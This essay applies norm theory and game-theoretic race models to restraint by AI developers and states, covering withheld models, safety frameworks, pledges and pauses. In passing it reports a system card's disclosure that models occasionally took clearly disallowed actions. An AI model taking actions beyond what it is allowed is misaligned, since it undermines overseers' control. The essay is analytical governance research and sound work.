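# How norms of restraint arise, spread and collapse among AI developers and states

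## What a restraint norm is and how to recognise one

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that actors of a certain kind will refrain from something they could do and might gain from. Political scientists have used the idea mainly to explain why states don't use some of their weapons. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence (AI), where companies and governments have promised to limit what they build, sell or permit, often without a law requiring them to keep those promises.

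The United States did not use nuclear weapons against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq could not have responded in kind, and a small bomb might have been effective on a desert battlefield, yet US officials effectively ruled the option out, as Price and Tannenwald recount in *Norms and Deterrence*. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a system card, a long technical report on a new model, for Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to offer to the general public. The model could find and exploit previously unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave it to a small number of partners for defensive work. In both cases an actor wholly or largely refrained from using something useful, but it is harder to tell whether a norm was the reason.

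### Definition

Scholars of international relations mostly start from Finnemore and Sikkink's (1998) definition of a norm, in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, as a "standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". Jurkovich (2019), in *What Isn't a Norm?*, divides this into a particular actor, a particular action, and a sense that the actor ought to perform it. A community must share this expectation, and it must be precise enough for people to identify a violator. In a restraint norm, the actor is expected to refrain from doing something. A taboo is an especially strong prohibition, which people follow without weighing the benefits of breaking it. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, stresses that the taboo is the belief about the behaviour, not the behaviour itself. Norms vary in strength and reach, so it makes more sense to ask how strong a norm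 is, and among whom, than whether it exists.

A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. One actor can make such a promise alone, but a norm needs others who expect the same conduct. Finnemore (2017) notes in *Cybersecurity and the Concept of Norms* that American complaints about states hacking foreign firms for commercial gain did not create a norm. One began to form only when China, Britain and other G20 countries agreed that states should not do this. A promise can also exceed what anyone expects. Philosophers call an act supererogatory if people are praised for doing it but not blamed for leaving it undone, and Jurkovich gives donating to charity as an example. A company that holds back a model could receive the same praise whether it is meeting an obligation or doing an optional good deed.

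Laws and treaties differ from norms because they can exist without any shared belief. The United States has ratified the UN Convention against Torture, yet Jurkovich cites a 2016 Reuters poll in which 63 percent of American respondents called torture often or sometimes justified. Governments sometimes ratify treaties for strategic reasons and with no intention of complying, so a signature does not prove that the signatory holds the belief. A norm can also exist without a law. Writing in 1999, Tannenwald found no explicit legal ban on the use of nuclear weapons, despite the norm against it. Writing a norm into a treaty or law, known as codification, can add the state's power to enforce it.

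Lack of interest is not restraint either. A company that lacks the computing power to train a leading model also shows no restraint by not training one, because it gives up nothing. A habit is also different from a norm. Jurkovich gives the example of American adults drinking coffee in the morning, which everyone expects but anyone may skip without reproach.

### Why restraint is hard to explain

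Explaining restraint means explaining why something did not happen, and Tannenwald calls the causes of such "nonevents" notoriously difficult to pin down. The non-use of nuclear weapons in the Cold War, for instance, coincided with the dominance of two blocs, an accepted division of Europe and an absence of conventional war between the major powers, any of which may have contributed. A researcher who infers a norm from restraint and then uses the norm to explain that restraint is arguing in a circle. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore insist on measuring a norm separately from the behaviour it is supposed to explain.

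Four explanations compete in most cases:

- The act is useless. The weapon would not work well on the battlefield, or the model would cost more to run than customers would pay.
- The actor fears retaliation from a rival that can answer in kind.
- The actor fears a precedent. The act would bring a gain now but would make it easier for others to do the same later, perhaps to the actor itself.
- Decision-makers think the act is wrong, whatever it would bring.

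March and Olsen (1998), in *The Institutional Dynamics of International Political Orders*, supply the usual terms for the difference between the last explanation and the others. Under a logic of consequences, people choose the option whose likely results best serve their aims. Under a logic of appropriateness, they ask what sort of actor they are, what sort of situation they are in, and what the rules therefore require of them. March and Olsen think that any particular action probably contains elements of both. They also describe one way the balance could shift. Actors may enter a relationship for what they can get from it, and with experience come to follow its rules as a matter of identity.

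A norm can operate through either logic. A leader who sees nothing wrong with a weapon may still weigh other people's outrage against using it, while another leader rejects the weapon because "we just don't do things like this", in Tannenwald's phrase. Even practical obstacles may stem from a norm. Price and Tannenwald argue that armies' lack of preparation for chemical warfare in the Second World War owed much to earlier legal and moral opposition. Some scholars now find the division into two camps too crude. *Nuclear Shibboleths* criticises recent research on nuclear non-use for conflating cost and credibility on the rationalist side, and for neglecting contestation, meaning open dispute about when a norm applies or whether it is valid, on the normative side.

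### Four tests

No single observation can show that a restraint norm exists, so researchers look for several kinds of evidence. One is whether the actor was really tempted. Its restraint is informative only if it could have done the thing, stood to gain from it and had little to fear. Tannenwald chose four American decisions about using nuclear weapons (Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf) in which the enemy could not have replied with nuclear weapons. She included Japan, where the United States did use them, for comparison. Sceptics answer that the United States never faced a truly hard test, because its vital interests were not at stake. Price and Tannenwald accept that this may be true, but reply that American leaders once considered nuclear use for stakes well short of survival, whereas people now widely assume that only the direst circumstances could justify it.

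Researchers also ask whether decision-makers cited the norm in private. Public statements tend to flatter the speaker, so minutes, memoirs and declassified papers are better sources. If only material considerations mattered, participants would discuss military usefulness, escalation and the supply of bombs. If a norm also influenced them, at least some would mention it, which Tannenwald calls "taboo talk". Remarks by officials who resented the constraint are especially strong evidence, since they had no motive to invent it. Tannenwald also looks at who had the burden of proof. In 1945 the few officials who doubted that the bomb should be used had to justify themselves, but over the following decades that burden moved to anyone who proposed using it. However, people may stop mentioning a norm once it is strong enough, so silence in the minutes is compatible with a very strong norm or with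 none.

A third sign is that violators hide or excuse what they did. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the American government's explanations of why it had to keep landmines in South Korea. The government would have had nothing to explain if there were no norm against mines. Jurkovich is warier of treating justifications as evidence of a norm, because people also justify optional good deeds as the right thing to do. Her objection applies more to the reasons people give for meeting a standard than to their excuses for falling short of it.

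Jurkovich puts most weight on whether others punish the violator through blame, exclusion or damage to their reputation. She takes such punishment to indicate that the conduct was obligatory, and regards it as both necessary and sufficient evidence of a norm. That seems too strong, because a norm that nobody breaks gives others nothing to punish. A rival may also punish a breach simply because the breach hurt it, so punishment by parties who lost nothing is better evidence.

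An invented case shows how the tests work together. Five companies can make software that copies a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. No law forbids selling it for use on people who have not consented, but none of the five does so. One of them, Lomax, is tempted, because customers are asking for it and an internal forecast predicts large profits. The minutes of a Lomax board meeting show a director remarking that no decent firm in the trade would sell it, and nobody asking her why. A competitor, Pell, then sells the service to one client under another name. When a newspaper finds out, Pell's chief executive blames a junior team. Two of the other companies, which had lost no business to Pell, leave a joint project with it at some expense to themselves. All four tests point to a norm. Suppose instead that Lomax's directors had talked only about the cost of handling complaints,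 that Pell had advertised the service openly, and that the others had copied it within a month. Then the companies had held back only because each had calculated that the service was not worth selling, until Pell reached a different conclusion.

Real cases are rarely this complete. Anthropic seems to have faced a real temptation in the Mythos decision, since within three months it was selling a public version, Fable 5, at double the price of its Opus models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). But some observers saw the original decision as marketing, or as a distraction from a shortage of computing power, in which case the company gave up less than it appeared to. The commentary *The Day After Mythos* reports these readings but is doubtful about them. Anthropic said its own safety policy did not require the decision, which is evidence against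 a rule already being in force. OpenAI also restricts full access to its cyber-capable models to vetted users, but similar conduct by two companies does not show that either would blame the other for dropping the restrictions.

### The actors and the limits in AI

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Their governments can regulate them, but are also customers and may want a capability that a company withholds. *The Day After Mythos* mentions reports that the US National Security Agency was preparing to use Mythos in offensive cyber operations. Rival states, above all the United States and China, may also fear that their own restraint will give the other an advantage, so an expectation that holds among companies may not hold among states.

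People have asked AI developers and states to accept four kinds of limits, which differ in how much each requires them to give up and in how easily an outsider could detect a breach.

Not building means not training a model, or delaying its training. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe a debate inside and outside the two companies about whether to train new models at all. Of all the limits, developers give up the most by not building, and outsiders can't easily detect a secret training run.

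Not releasing means training a model but keeping it from the public. A breach is obvious because releases are public, but the limit does not cover internal use. Mills attributes some of the industry's most serious safety incidents to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

Not serving certain uses means selling a model while refusing some requests. Fable 5 passes certain questions about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a less capable model, along with some requests connected with distillation, which is training another model on a model's outputs. A single filter can combine restraint with self-interest, because blocking help with weapons protects the public and blocking distillation also protects the company's product from imitators.

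Disclosing means publishing test results, risks and failures. In the Mythos system card, for example, Anthropic reported rare instances in which its models had taken clearly disallowed actions. Disclosing limits a company's secrecy but does not change its models. It matters mainly for verification, which is how others check that an actor is keeping its promise.

Developers have brought several of these limits together in frontier safety frameworks, which are published company policies on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards or limits. Anthropic describes its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, as voluntary. The policy sets thresholds for the dangers that concern the company. One threshold is the ability to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. Another is the ability to speed up AI research so much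 that two years of progress fit into one. Company staff and outside experts test each major model, and the Responsible Scaling Officer decides how the results change the company's assessment of risk. If a model may have dangerous abilities, the company adds safeguards such as filters that block requests in real time.

Applying a developer's framework requires a lot of judgement. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold for speeding up research, but was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. The company also writes the policy, applies it and can amend it. A framework is therefore a set of voluntary commitments, and it is backed by a norm only if other developers, governments or the public expect the company to keep them and react when it does not.

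### Kinds of evidence

Theorists of norm change, such as Finnemore and Sikkink with their three-stage model, study how an expectation gains supporters and becomes a habit. Formal modellers work out when a competitor does better by holding back, given what it knows about its rivals. Historians of chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and landmines study what moved particular governments, which neither theorists nor modellers can establish. They use process tracing, which means reconstructing a decision from records to see which causes were at work. Scholars who compare many norms can ask what the lasting ones have in common. Experimenters can change one feature of a situation at a time and measure its effect on people's choices, though their subjects are rarely the people who would decide in a crisis. Studies of earlier pledges by industries and scientists provide evidence on whether competitors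 keep promises that no law enforces. For AI, auditors have compared companies' promises with their actions, and the record up to December 2026 includes cases in which developers and governments had to choose between a limit and an advantage.

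## The theory of how norms start, spread and become habit

Most research on how norms change starts from the model that Finnemore and Sikkink published in 1998. They divide the life of a norm into three stages: emergence, when campaigners win over the first few states; a cascade, when the norm passes a tipping point and many more states quickly follow; and internalization, when people follow the norm from habit, law or routine and seldom debate it. Different people advance the norm at each stage, and for different reasons. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore think that scholars often disagree about whether people follow norms by choice or by habit because they have studied different stages. They take most of their examples from women's suffrage and the laws of war.

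### From campaign to habit

A norm starts with norm entrepreneurs, people or groups who campaign for a standard that most others do not yet accept. Henry Dunant, a Geneva banker, was at the battle of Solferino in 1859, which led him to help found what became the International Committee of the Red Cross. He and his colleagues promoted the first Geneva Convention, which protects medical staff and the wounded in war. Finnemore and Sikkink find the motives of such campaigners very hard to explain without reference to empathy, altruism and belief in the cause.

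Norm entrepreneurs work by persuasion, and they always have to argue against some existing standard. Dunant had to win over commanders who treated captured doctors and supplies as spoils of war. Some entrepreneurs deliberately break the existing standard to draw attention to it. Suffragettes, for example, chained themselves to fences, smashed windows and refused to pay taxes. Entrepreneurs also need an organisational platform for promoting the norm, which may be a group founded for the purpose or a standing institution such as the World Bank, whose staff and aims then influence the norm. Many of the Bank's economists resisted norms about fighting poverty because they could not quantify the costs and benefits. An institution like the Bank has leverage over poor states, but entrepreneurs can rarely coerce a powerful state.

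Most norms also have to be written into international rules before they can reach a tipping point. These rules define what counts as a violation and help states coordinate penalties. Suffrage was an exception and began to cascade without such rules.

Finnemore and Sikkink claim that norms rarely reach a tipping point before one-third of all states have adopted them. By 1930, more than eighty years after the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, twenty states had given women the vote, about a third of those then in existence. Some 48 countries followed in the next twenty years. Similarly, about a third of states supported a ban on landmines by May 1997, a few months before that norm began to spread rapidly.

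A norm's spread also depends on which states adopt it. A state is "critical" if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without that state. Britain and France produced landmines, so their support for a ban mattered more than that of a country without mines. A state can also be critical because of its moral stature, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. A norm needs some critical states but not all of them, and the landmine ban spread without the United States. Finnemore and Sikkink call these hypotheses tentative and acknowledge that nobody had explained why norms tip or how to predict when one will.

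During the cascade, pressure from abroad matters more than campaigning at home. Before 1930 no country gave women the vote without strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, whereas later adopters did so even without such pressure. In the process Finnemore and Sikkink call socialization, states that have adopted the norm praise those that follow and censure those that do not, sometimes backing this with sanctions or aid. International organisations and campaigners help by monitoring compliance. The Red Cross, for instance, helped states teach soldiers the new rules of war and publicised violations.

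Governments respond to this pressure for three reasons. The first is legitimacy. Citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so disapproval abroad can weaken it at home. Governments also conform to show that they belong to a group, such as liberal or European states. Finally, leaders want esteem, both from others and from themselves. The evidence for conformity and esteem comes from psychological research on individuals, which Finnemore and Sikkink concede is difficult to extend to states.

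Few people now discuss whether women should vote or whether slavery is useful, because the norms on these questions have been internalized. This happens mainly through law, professions and bureaucracies. Medical schools train doctors to value life, and armies train soldiers to sacrifice it for certain goals. As governments hire more professionals, their policies come to reflect what those professionals learned in training. Repetition has a similar effect, because officials who often work together on technical tasks can come to trust each other by habit.

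### Which norms succeed

Finnemore and Sikkink collected several hypotheses about why some norms spread and others do not. Norms should spread more easily if they are clear and specific rather than vague or complicated, or if they have already survived challenges. A norm is more likely to spread if its first adopters are prominent, meaning that other states regard them as successful and want to resemble them. States that are insecure about their standing should adopt new norms most eagerly. Japan, for example, was more open than Germany to international norms on refugees, which one scholar attributed to Japan's insecurity about its position as a political leader.

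The content of the norm may also matter. Keck and Sikkink argued that campaigns succeed most often when they concern legal equality or bodily harm to vulnerable or innocent people, especially when only a few steps separate the cause from the injury. Richard Price did not accept that content is decisive, and denied that chemical weapons are any more terrible than weapons that states have never prohibited.

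New norms also gain support more easily when they fit existing ones, but campaigners often have to make the connection. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress while they used that name, since many people approve of male circumcision. They gained support after they renamed it female genital mutilation and presented it as violence against women, which connected it to established human rights norms.

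The last hypothesis, about timing, is that a war or a depression can discredit the losing side's ideas, or those that people blame for the collapse, and so create an opening for other ideas. Finnemore and Sikkink also suspected that norms were spreading faster by the late twentieth century. A norm on violence against women had gone from emergence to cascade in under twenty years.

### Local adaptation, praise and stigma

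In the 1998 model, states mostly accept a norm or resist it. Amitav Acharya (2004), in *How Ideas Spread*, objects that this treats the recipients of a norm as pupils and their resistance as a fault. He argues that their existing beliefs may form a legitimate order, and that they often change a foreign norm before accepting it, a process he calls localization. Outsiders can present a norm in local terms, but in localization, local actors change the norm itself, keeping only what suits them, mainly to strengthen their existing institutions. Acharya takes the idea from historians of Southeast Asia, who found that the region's rulers had sought out Indian religious and political ideas that increased their own authority.

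Acharya compares two proposals that reached the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in the 1990s. One came from the European idea of "common security", which its supporters had recast for Asia as "cooperative security". ASEAN adopted a modified form of it: it began formal security talks among its members, became more open to a role for outside powers, and took a central role in a new security institution for the wider region. The other proposal would have let members involve themselves in each other's domestic problems. It conflicted with ASEAN's norm of non-interference and produced only weak policy instruments. Acharya argues that local leaders could reshape the security norm to fit their earlier beliefs, and even make those beliefs more appealing, but could not do the same with the norm of involvement in domestic problems. Two cases from one region cannot establish how common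 localization is, but they show that the same organisation can adapt one foreign norm and reject another within a decade.

Margarita Petrova (2019), in *Naming and Praising in Humanitarian Norm Development*, revises the account of the cascade by studying the treaties that banned landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In her account, states joined early because they wanted to lead and campaigners praised them for it, not because they were copying other states or because laggards were publicly shamed. These cascades also began sooner than earlier theorists had expected. The United States, Russia and China opposed both treaties, and Petrova argues that a norm can take off because great powers oppose it. One plausible reason is that a smaller state wins more recognition for leading a cause that the largest states have refused to lead.

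Stigma marks a state or a weapon as disreputable. A government that others label a "rogue state" loses trust and credibility, and finds it harder to strike deals. Campaigners often publicise the gap between a leader's words and actions, hoping that the discomfort will lead to a change of policy. This can work only if the leader values the critics' opinion. A government whose supporters despise the critics may even gain from the criticism.

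### Objections and replies

Critics say the model describes norms that succeeded. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that they built it largely by induction from existing studies, and Acharya notes that scholars in this tradition have often sought out cases of fundamental change. The one-third threshold, for example, comes from norms that went on to cascade, so it doesn't show how many others reached a third of states and stalled.

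Defenders can reply that the 1998 article does discuss a failure, the temperance campaign against alcohol. Many of the same people had campaigned against slavery or for women's suffrage, so lack of skill probably doesn't explain it. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that the difference was harm to innocent people, and add that norms against drinking and smoking grew stronger once the public learned about fetal alcohol syndrome and second-hand smoke. The comparison is useful, but it is a single case, and they explained it after they knew the outcome. Failure has since become a subject in its own right, with a chapter in Gholiagha, Orchard and Wiener's *The Oxford Handbook of Norms Research in International Relations* (2025).

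Critics also complain that the model runs in one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink say that a norm may never complete its life cycle and that established norms face competition from new ones, but they don't explain how an internalized norm weakens. Later scholars therefore study contestation at every stage. *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations* (Lesch and Zimmermann, 2025) reviews explanations of decay that range from crises to precedents. *Contesting the World* (Cambridge University Press, 2024) describes contestation as reactive when actors object to a norm and may go on to violate it, proactive when they try to improve it, and interpretive when they understand it differently from the wider community.

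Disputes over what a norm means can damage it even when nobody openly rejects it. *A Rhetorical Approach to Norm Change* (2025) examines the American debates over torture and "enhanced interrogation" during the War on Terror. An official who insists that a method is not torture leaves the prohibition in place but narrows what it covers.

Conduct can also drift without anyone arguing for a change. Bernstein, Glas and Laurence (2025), in *Norms, Practices, and Social Change in Global Politics*, note that rules and everyday practice can change independently. For example, most outside observers see large changes in how United Nations peacekeepers use force, while the peacekeepers themselves often describe continuity. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) raises a similar possibility for AI companies, whose standards may slip a little with each release that causes no visible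 problems. Its argument is conceptual and does not establish that this is happening. But if it is right, habit can entrench a lowered standard as easily as a high one, so the final stage of the model offers less protection than it appears to.

If researchers identify a tipping point only by the cascade that followed it, using it to explain the cascade is circular. This criticism applies less to the suffrage study, which found that late adopters, unlike early ones, faced no domestic pressure. Researchers can check for that pressure without referring to the cascade. But the two decades after 1930 include a world war, and under the timing hypothesis the war alone could have spread the norm.

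Finally, governments in the cascade stage have a reason to sign without complying, because a signature alone may earn them some legitimacy and esteem. Luciano Floridi (2026), in *Normative Inflation and the Crying Wolf Effect*, argues that each new declaration on AI without enforcement makes the next one less credible. He distinguishes soft law that leads towards binding rules from soft law that substitutes for them. Signs of the first kind are a review date, a timetable for a binding successor, duties for named actors, and monitoring. He finds that most of the prominent international statements on AI are substitutes.

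Defenders of declarations can answer that empty promises sometimes gain force later, when campaigners hold governments to them. Floridi himself accepts that decades of non-binding frameworks shaped Europe's data protection law. He also says he would be proved wrong by evidence that successive declarations had made binding agreements more likely.

### What the theory predicts for AI companies

Researchers have only occasionally applied the life-cycle model to AI. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) used its three stages to consider how a norm against using language models for propaganda might arise. It suggested that the marketing and public relations industries could refuse to sell such services to politicians. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) proposed studying socialization once AI's governing institutions had become more settled.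 Pakpahan and Ermansyah (2025) used the life cycle to analyse the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a statement that began with a Vatican academy, and its principles of transparency, inclusion and accountability. A company can endorse such principles without giving up a profitable model, so their spread is weak evidence of restraint. None of the 55 chapter titles in the handbook by Gholiagha and colleagues mentions AI or companies. Predictions about AI developers therefore rest mostly on analogy with states.

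Some of a state's motives have counterparts in AI companies, whose need for good standing with regulators resembles a state's need for legitimacy. OpenAI's *A Blueprint for a Federal Framework* (2026) cites developers' voluntary commitments as building blocks for the American law the company wants. Using commitments this way gives developers a reason to make promises, and to prefer ones that would suit them as law. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, which grades AI companies on safety, reports that five large developers published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks had "weak teeth".

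Staff are the closest thing a company has to citizens whose consent it needs. Skilled researchers can leave and publicly explain why, as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders did after leaving OpenAI. They can also be norm entrepreneurs, but they lose their platform inside the company if they leave.

Customers have a weaker influence. Finnemore and Sikkink mention activists who bypassed governments and pressed McDonald's over its sandwich containers. Customers could see the containers, but few AI customers can judge how well a developer has tested its model. They depend on outside graders such as the Future of Life Institute, whose index lists each company's progress alongside recommendations. Executives may care about such praise, as governments did in Petrova's account, and a company that wants to be known for safety has a reason to move first.

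Other motives do not carry over from states to companies. A state that gives up landmines remains a state, but a company that gives up revenue may lose its investors or be unable to pay for its next model. A government can also confirm its identity as a liberal state by accepting a limit, whereas a strict limit on building could stop a company from being a frontier developer, since that status depends on building some of the most capable models. Sweijs and Romansky (2024) list a similar obstacle to norms on military AI, the perception that AI is crucial to competitive advantage.

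The theory therefore predicts that companies will adopt limits readily when outsiders can see them do it and the limits require little of them, and slowly when a limit would hold back their best models. It also predicts that rules against helping people make weapons, where the route to bodily harm is short, will spread more easily than limits on using AI to speed up AI research, where the harm is indirect. The early figures fit the first prediction. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reports that several companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later, but only twelve of the twenty had done so when METR made its count. The one-third rule is of little help here, because nobody has settled which companies to count. The idea of a critical adopter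 is more useful, because a promise not to build a dangerous model matters most when it comes from a company that could build it.

Internalization would probably have to come through law, since AI researchers have no licensing body like those that discipline doctors. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compared American state bills on frontier AI up to June 2026. The strictest had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. Such laws can make it harder for companies to abandon their present limits, but they do little to tighten them.

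## Models of rivals deciding whether to hold back

Finnemore and Sikkink put the tipping point of a norm at about a third of states, but could not explain why norms tip. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had described one possible mechanism twenty years earlier, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). He gave each person a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must do something before that person does it too. At the threshold, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that person. Anyone who knows how thresholds vary within a group can calculate how many members will eventually join.

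### Thresholds

Suppose ten AI developers are considering a pledge not to release models above a certain level of danger. Each has a threshold, the number of other developers that must sign before it will. One developer has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 9. The developer with threshold 0 signs, which is enough for the one with threshold 1. Their two signatures are enough for the one with threshold 2, and the process continues until all ten have signed.

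If the second developer's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first still signs, but everyone else is waiting for at least two signatures, so the pledge stops at one. An observer might conclude that the first industry cared about safety and the second did not, although nine of the ten developers are as willing as before. Average willingness is also a poor guide to the outcome. If all ten had a threshold of 1, they would be much more willing on average than the original group, but nobody would sign first. The tipping point therefore depends on how thresholds vary within the group, and it need not always fall at a third.

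A pledge can also unravel. In another version of the example with thresholds 0 to 9, all ten developers have signed, and each stays only while the number of other signatories is at least its threshold. The developer with threshold 0 then leaves for its own reasons, such as a new chief executive.

- Nine remain, and each sees eight others. That is too few for the developer with threshold 9, which leaves.
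- Eight remain, and each sees seven others, so the developer with threshold 8 leaves.
- Those with thresholds 7, 6, 5, 4 and 3 leave in turn for the same reason.
- The last two have thresholds 1 and 2, and each sees one other. The developer with threshold 2 leaves, and the last one, now alone, leaves as well.

The number of developers who leave depends on which one leaves first. If the developer with threshold 9 had left, the other nine would each have seen eight others holding back and stayed. If the one with threshold 5 had left, four more would have followed and five would have remained. A pledge is more stable when its members can tolerate some departures. With thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 8, any one developer could leave without causing another to leave.

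Real developers don't count every signatory equally, and may care only about their closest rival. They may also stay in a public pledge after the number of signatories falls below their threshold for joining, because leaving attracts blame. But some restraint does depend on what rivals do, as Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause suggests.

### Two rivals

Game theory can explain where a threshold comes from. Suppose two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or build. Each gets R if both hold back and P if both build. If only one builds, it gets T, the temptation payoff, and the other gets S. In a prisoner's dilemma, T is the largest, followed by R, P and S. The table uses T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0, and lists A's payoff first.

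| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A builds | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. So A builds regardless of what it expects B to do, and so does B. Each gets 1, when each would have got 3 if both had held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

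In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, R is larger than T. Swapping the 5 and the 3 produces one.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 5, 5 | 0, 3 |
| A builds | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now A does best by matching B's choice, whether that is to hold back or to build. Mutual restraint and mutual building are both equilibria, meaning that neither side can gain by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, A should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that B will. The obstacle to mutual restraint is mistrust, so a credible promise or a good inspection could be enough to secure it.

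A restraint norm can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Suppose a developer loses staff and reputation worth 3 points if it builds while its rival holds back. Its payoff from doing so, T, then falls from 5 to 2, below the 3 it would get from mutual restraint.

Scholars disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for language models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives a prisoner's dilemma between countries by assuming that each values its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, and that safety work slows progress. Both countries then cut safety work to the minimum. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that countries care about relative capability.

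*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that can produce either game. Two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. Both race if they consider the harm from losing control of the technology small relative to the prize, and both pause out of self-interest if they consider it large enough. Between these extremes, the model produces either an assurance game or a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. Racing is most likely when the two states are level and the winner takes everything.

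Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, making a mutual pause more plausible. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, but their model depends on what governments believe. Two of the seven authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor would pause too, and answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, take these remarks to suggest that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. However, the remarks fit both games, because players in both prefer mutual restraint to mutual building. The games differ in whether a company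 would build while its rivals held back, and an executive who intended to do so would have no reason to admit it.

### Repeated play and hidden breaches

Rivals who meet repeatedly can sustain restraint even in a prisoner's dilemma. Let δ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that each rival puts on the next round compared with the present one. This weight is low for a company that is impatient or expects the competition to end soon. Suppose both follow a "grim trigger" strategy, holding back until the other builds and then building in every later round.

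A developer that always holds back gets R in every round, which is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, or R/(1−δ). One that breaks the limit gets T once and P in every round after that, which is worth T + δP/(1−δ). Holding back is at least as good when

R/(1−δ) ≥ T + δP/(1−δ), which simplifies to **δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P)**.

The numerator is the one-round gain from a breach, and the denominator is the loss from punishment in each later round. With the payoffs above, δ must be at least 2/4, or 0.5.

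This assumes that the rival sees the breach after one round. If it stays hidden for k rounds, the violator collects T in each of those rounds before the punishment starts, and the condition becomes δ^k ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). With the right-hand side at 0.5, δ must be at least about 0.79 when k is 3 and about 0.94 when k is 12. Verification lowers the δ required by making k smaller.

Even very patient rivals may fail to hold back, because building in every round is also an equilibrium. Under a grim trigger, where each developer holds back until it detects a breach and then builds in every later round, one false alarm ends restraint for good. With more than two developers, those that respond to a breach by building also hurt those that kept the limit.

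### When one breach could win the race

In this argument, the rival punishes a breach by building too, which cuts the violator's payoff from T to P. If a breach creates a lead that the rival can never close, the violator gets 5 in every round instead of the 3 from restraint, so more patience makes a breach more attractive. Suppose instead that a breach wins permanently with probability w and otherwise brings the usual punishment after one round. The condition for restraint becomes δ(1−w) ≥ (T−R)/(T−P). If w is a quarter, δ must be at least 0.67. If w is a half or more, no amount of patience is enough.

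Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, applies similar reasoning to a pause between a leading and a following country, a plan that others have proposed for the United States and China. In Gan's model, a country gets a payoff of 3.2 from a secret advance that its rival does not answer in time, 2.5 from a mutual pause, 1.0 from a race and 0.6 from waiting while the other advances. The rival can answer a secret advance only within a certain period, so inspectors must find it quickly. To deter a breach, they need a 32 percent chance of finding it in time, which is the ratio (T−R)/(T−P) again, with Gan's numbers. A modest chance of detection is therefore enough for deterrence, but it is not very safe, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

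Gan also finds that the time available for a response shrinks during a pause. Because computing power keeps growing, a secret programme launched at the start of the pause could reach the leader's frozen level in 12 months, but one launched two years later could do so in under six. Inspectors must then work faster, which costs more. In Gan's example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperating once the pause has lasted 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

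These dates are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide some of the values behind the payoffs. The dates also depend on assuming that a temporary lead is decisive. In Gan's numbers, a follower that cheated from the first day of a three-year pause would overtake the leader, but the leader would still reach the final level of capability first after restarting. If only finishing first matters, the follower would not win by cheating.

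In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh study two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. Once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. When that risk is low, both race. When it is high, a firm does better by not racing at full speed, even if its rival always races. In between, there is one equilibrium in which both firms race and another in which both keep pace with safety research. Both prefer the second, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone.

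Fudenberg and Koh then assume that each firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model. A firm that stops holding back can race unseen until then, and it keeps the resulting lead even after its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, restraint therefore survives only if the delay before deployment is short enough. At high levels it survives any delay, because getting ahead of safety research is too dangerous to be worth the extra profit.

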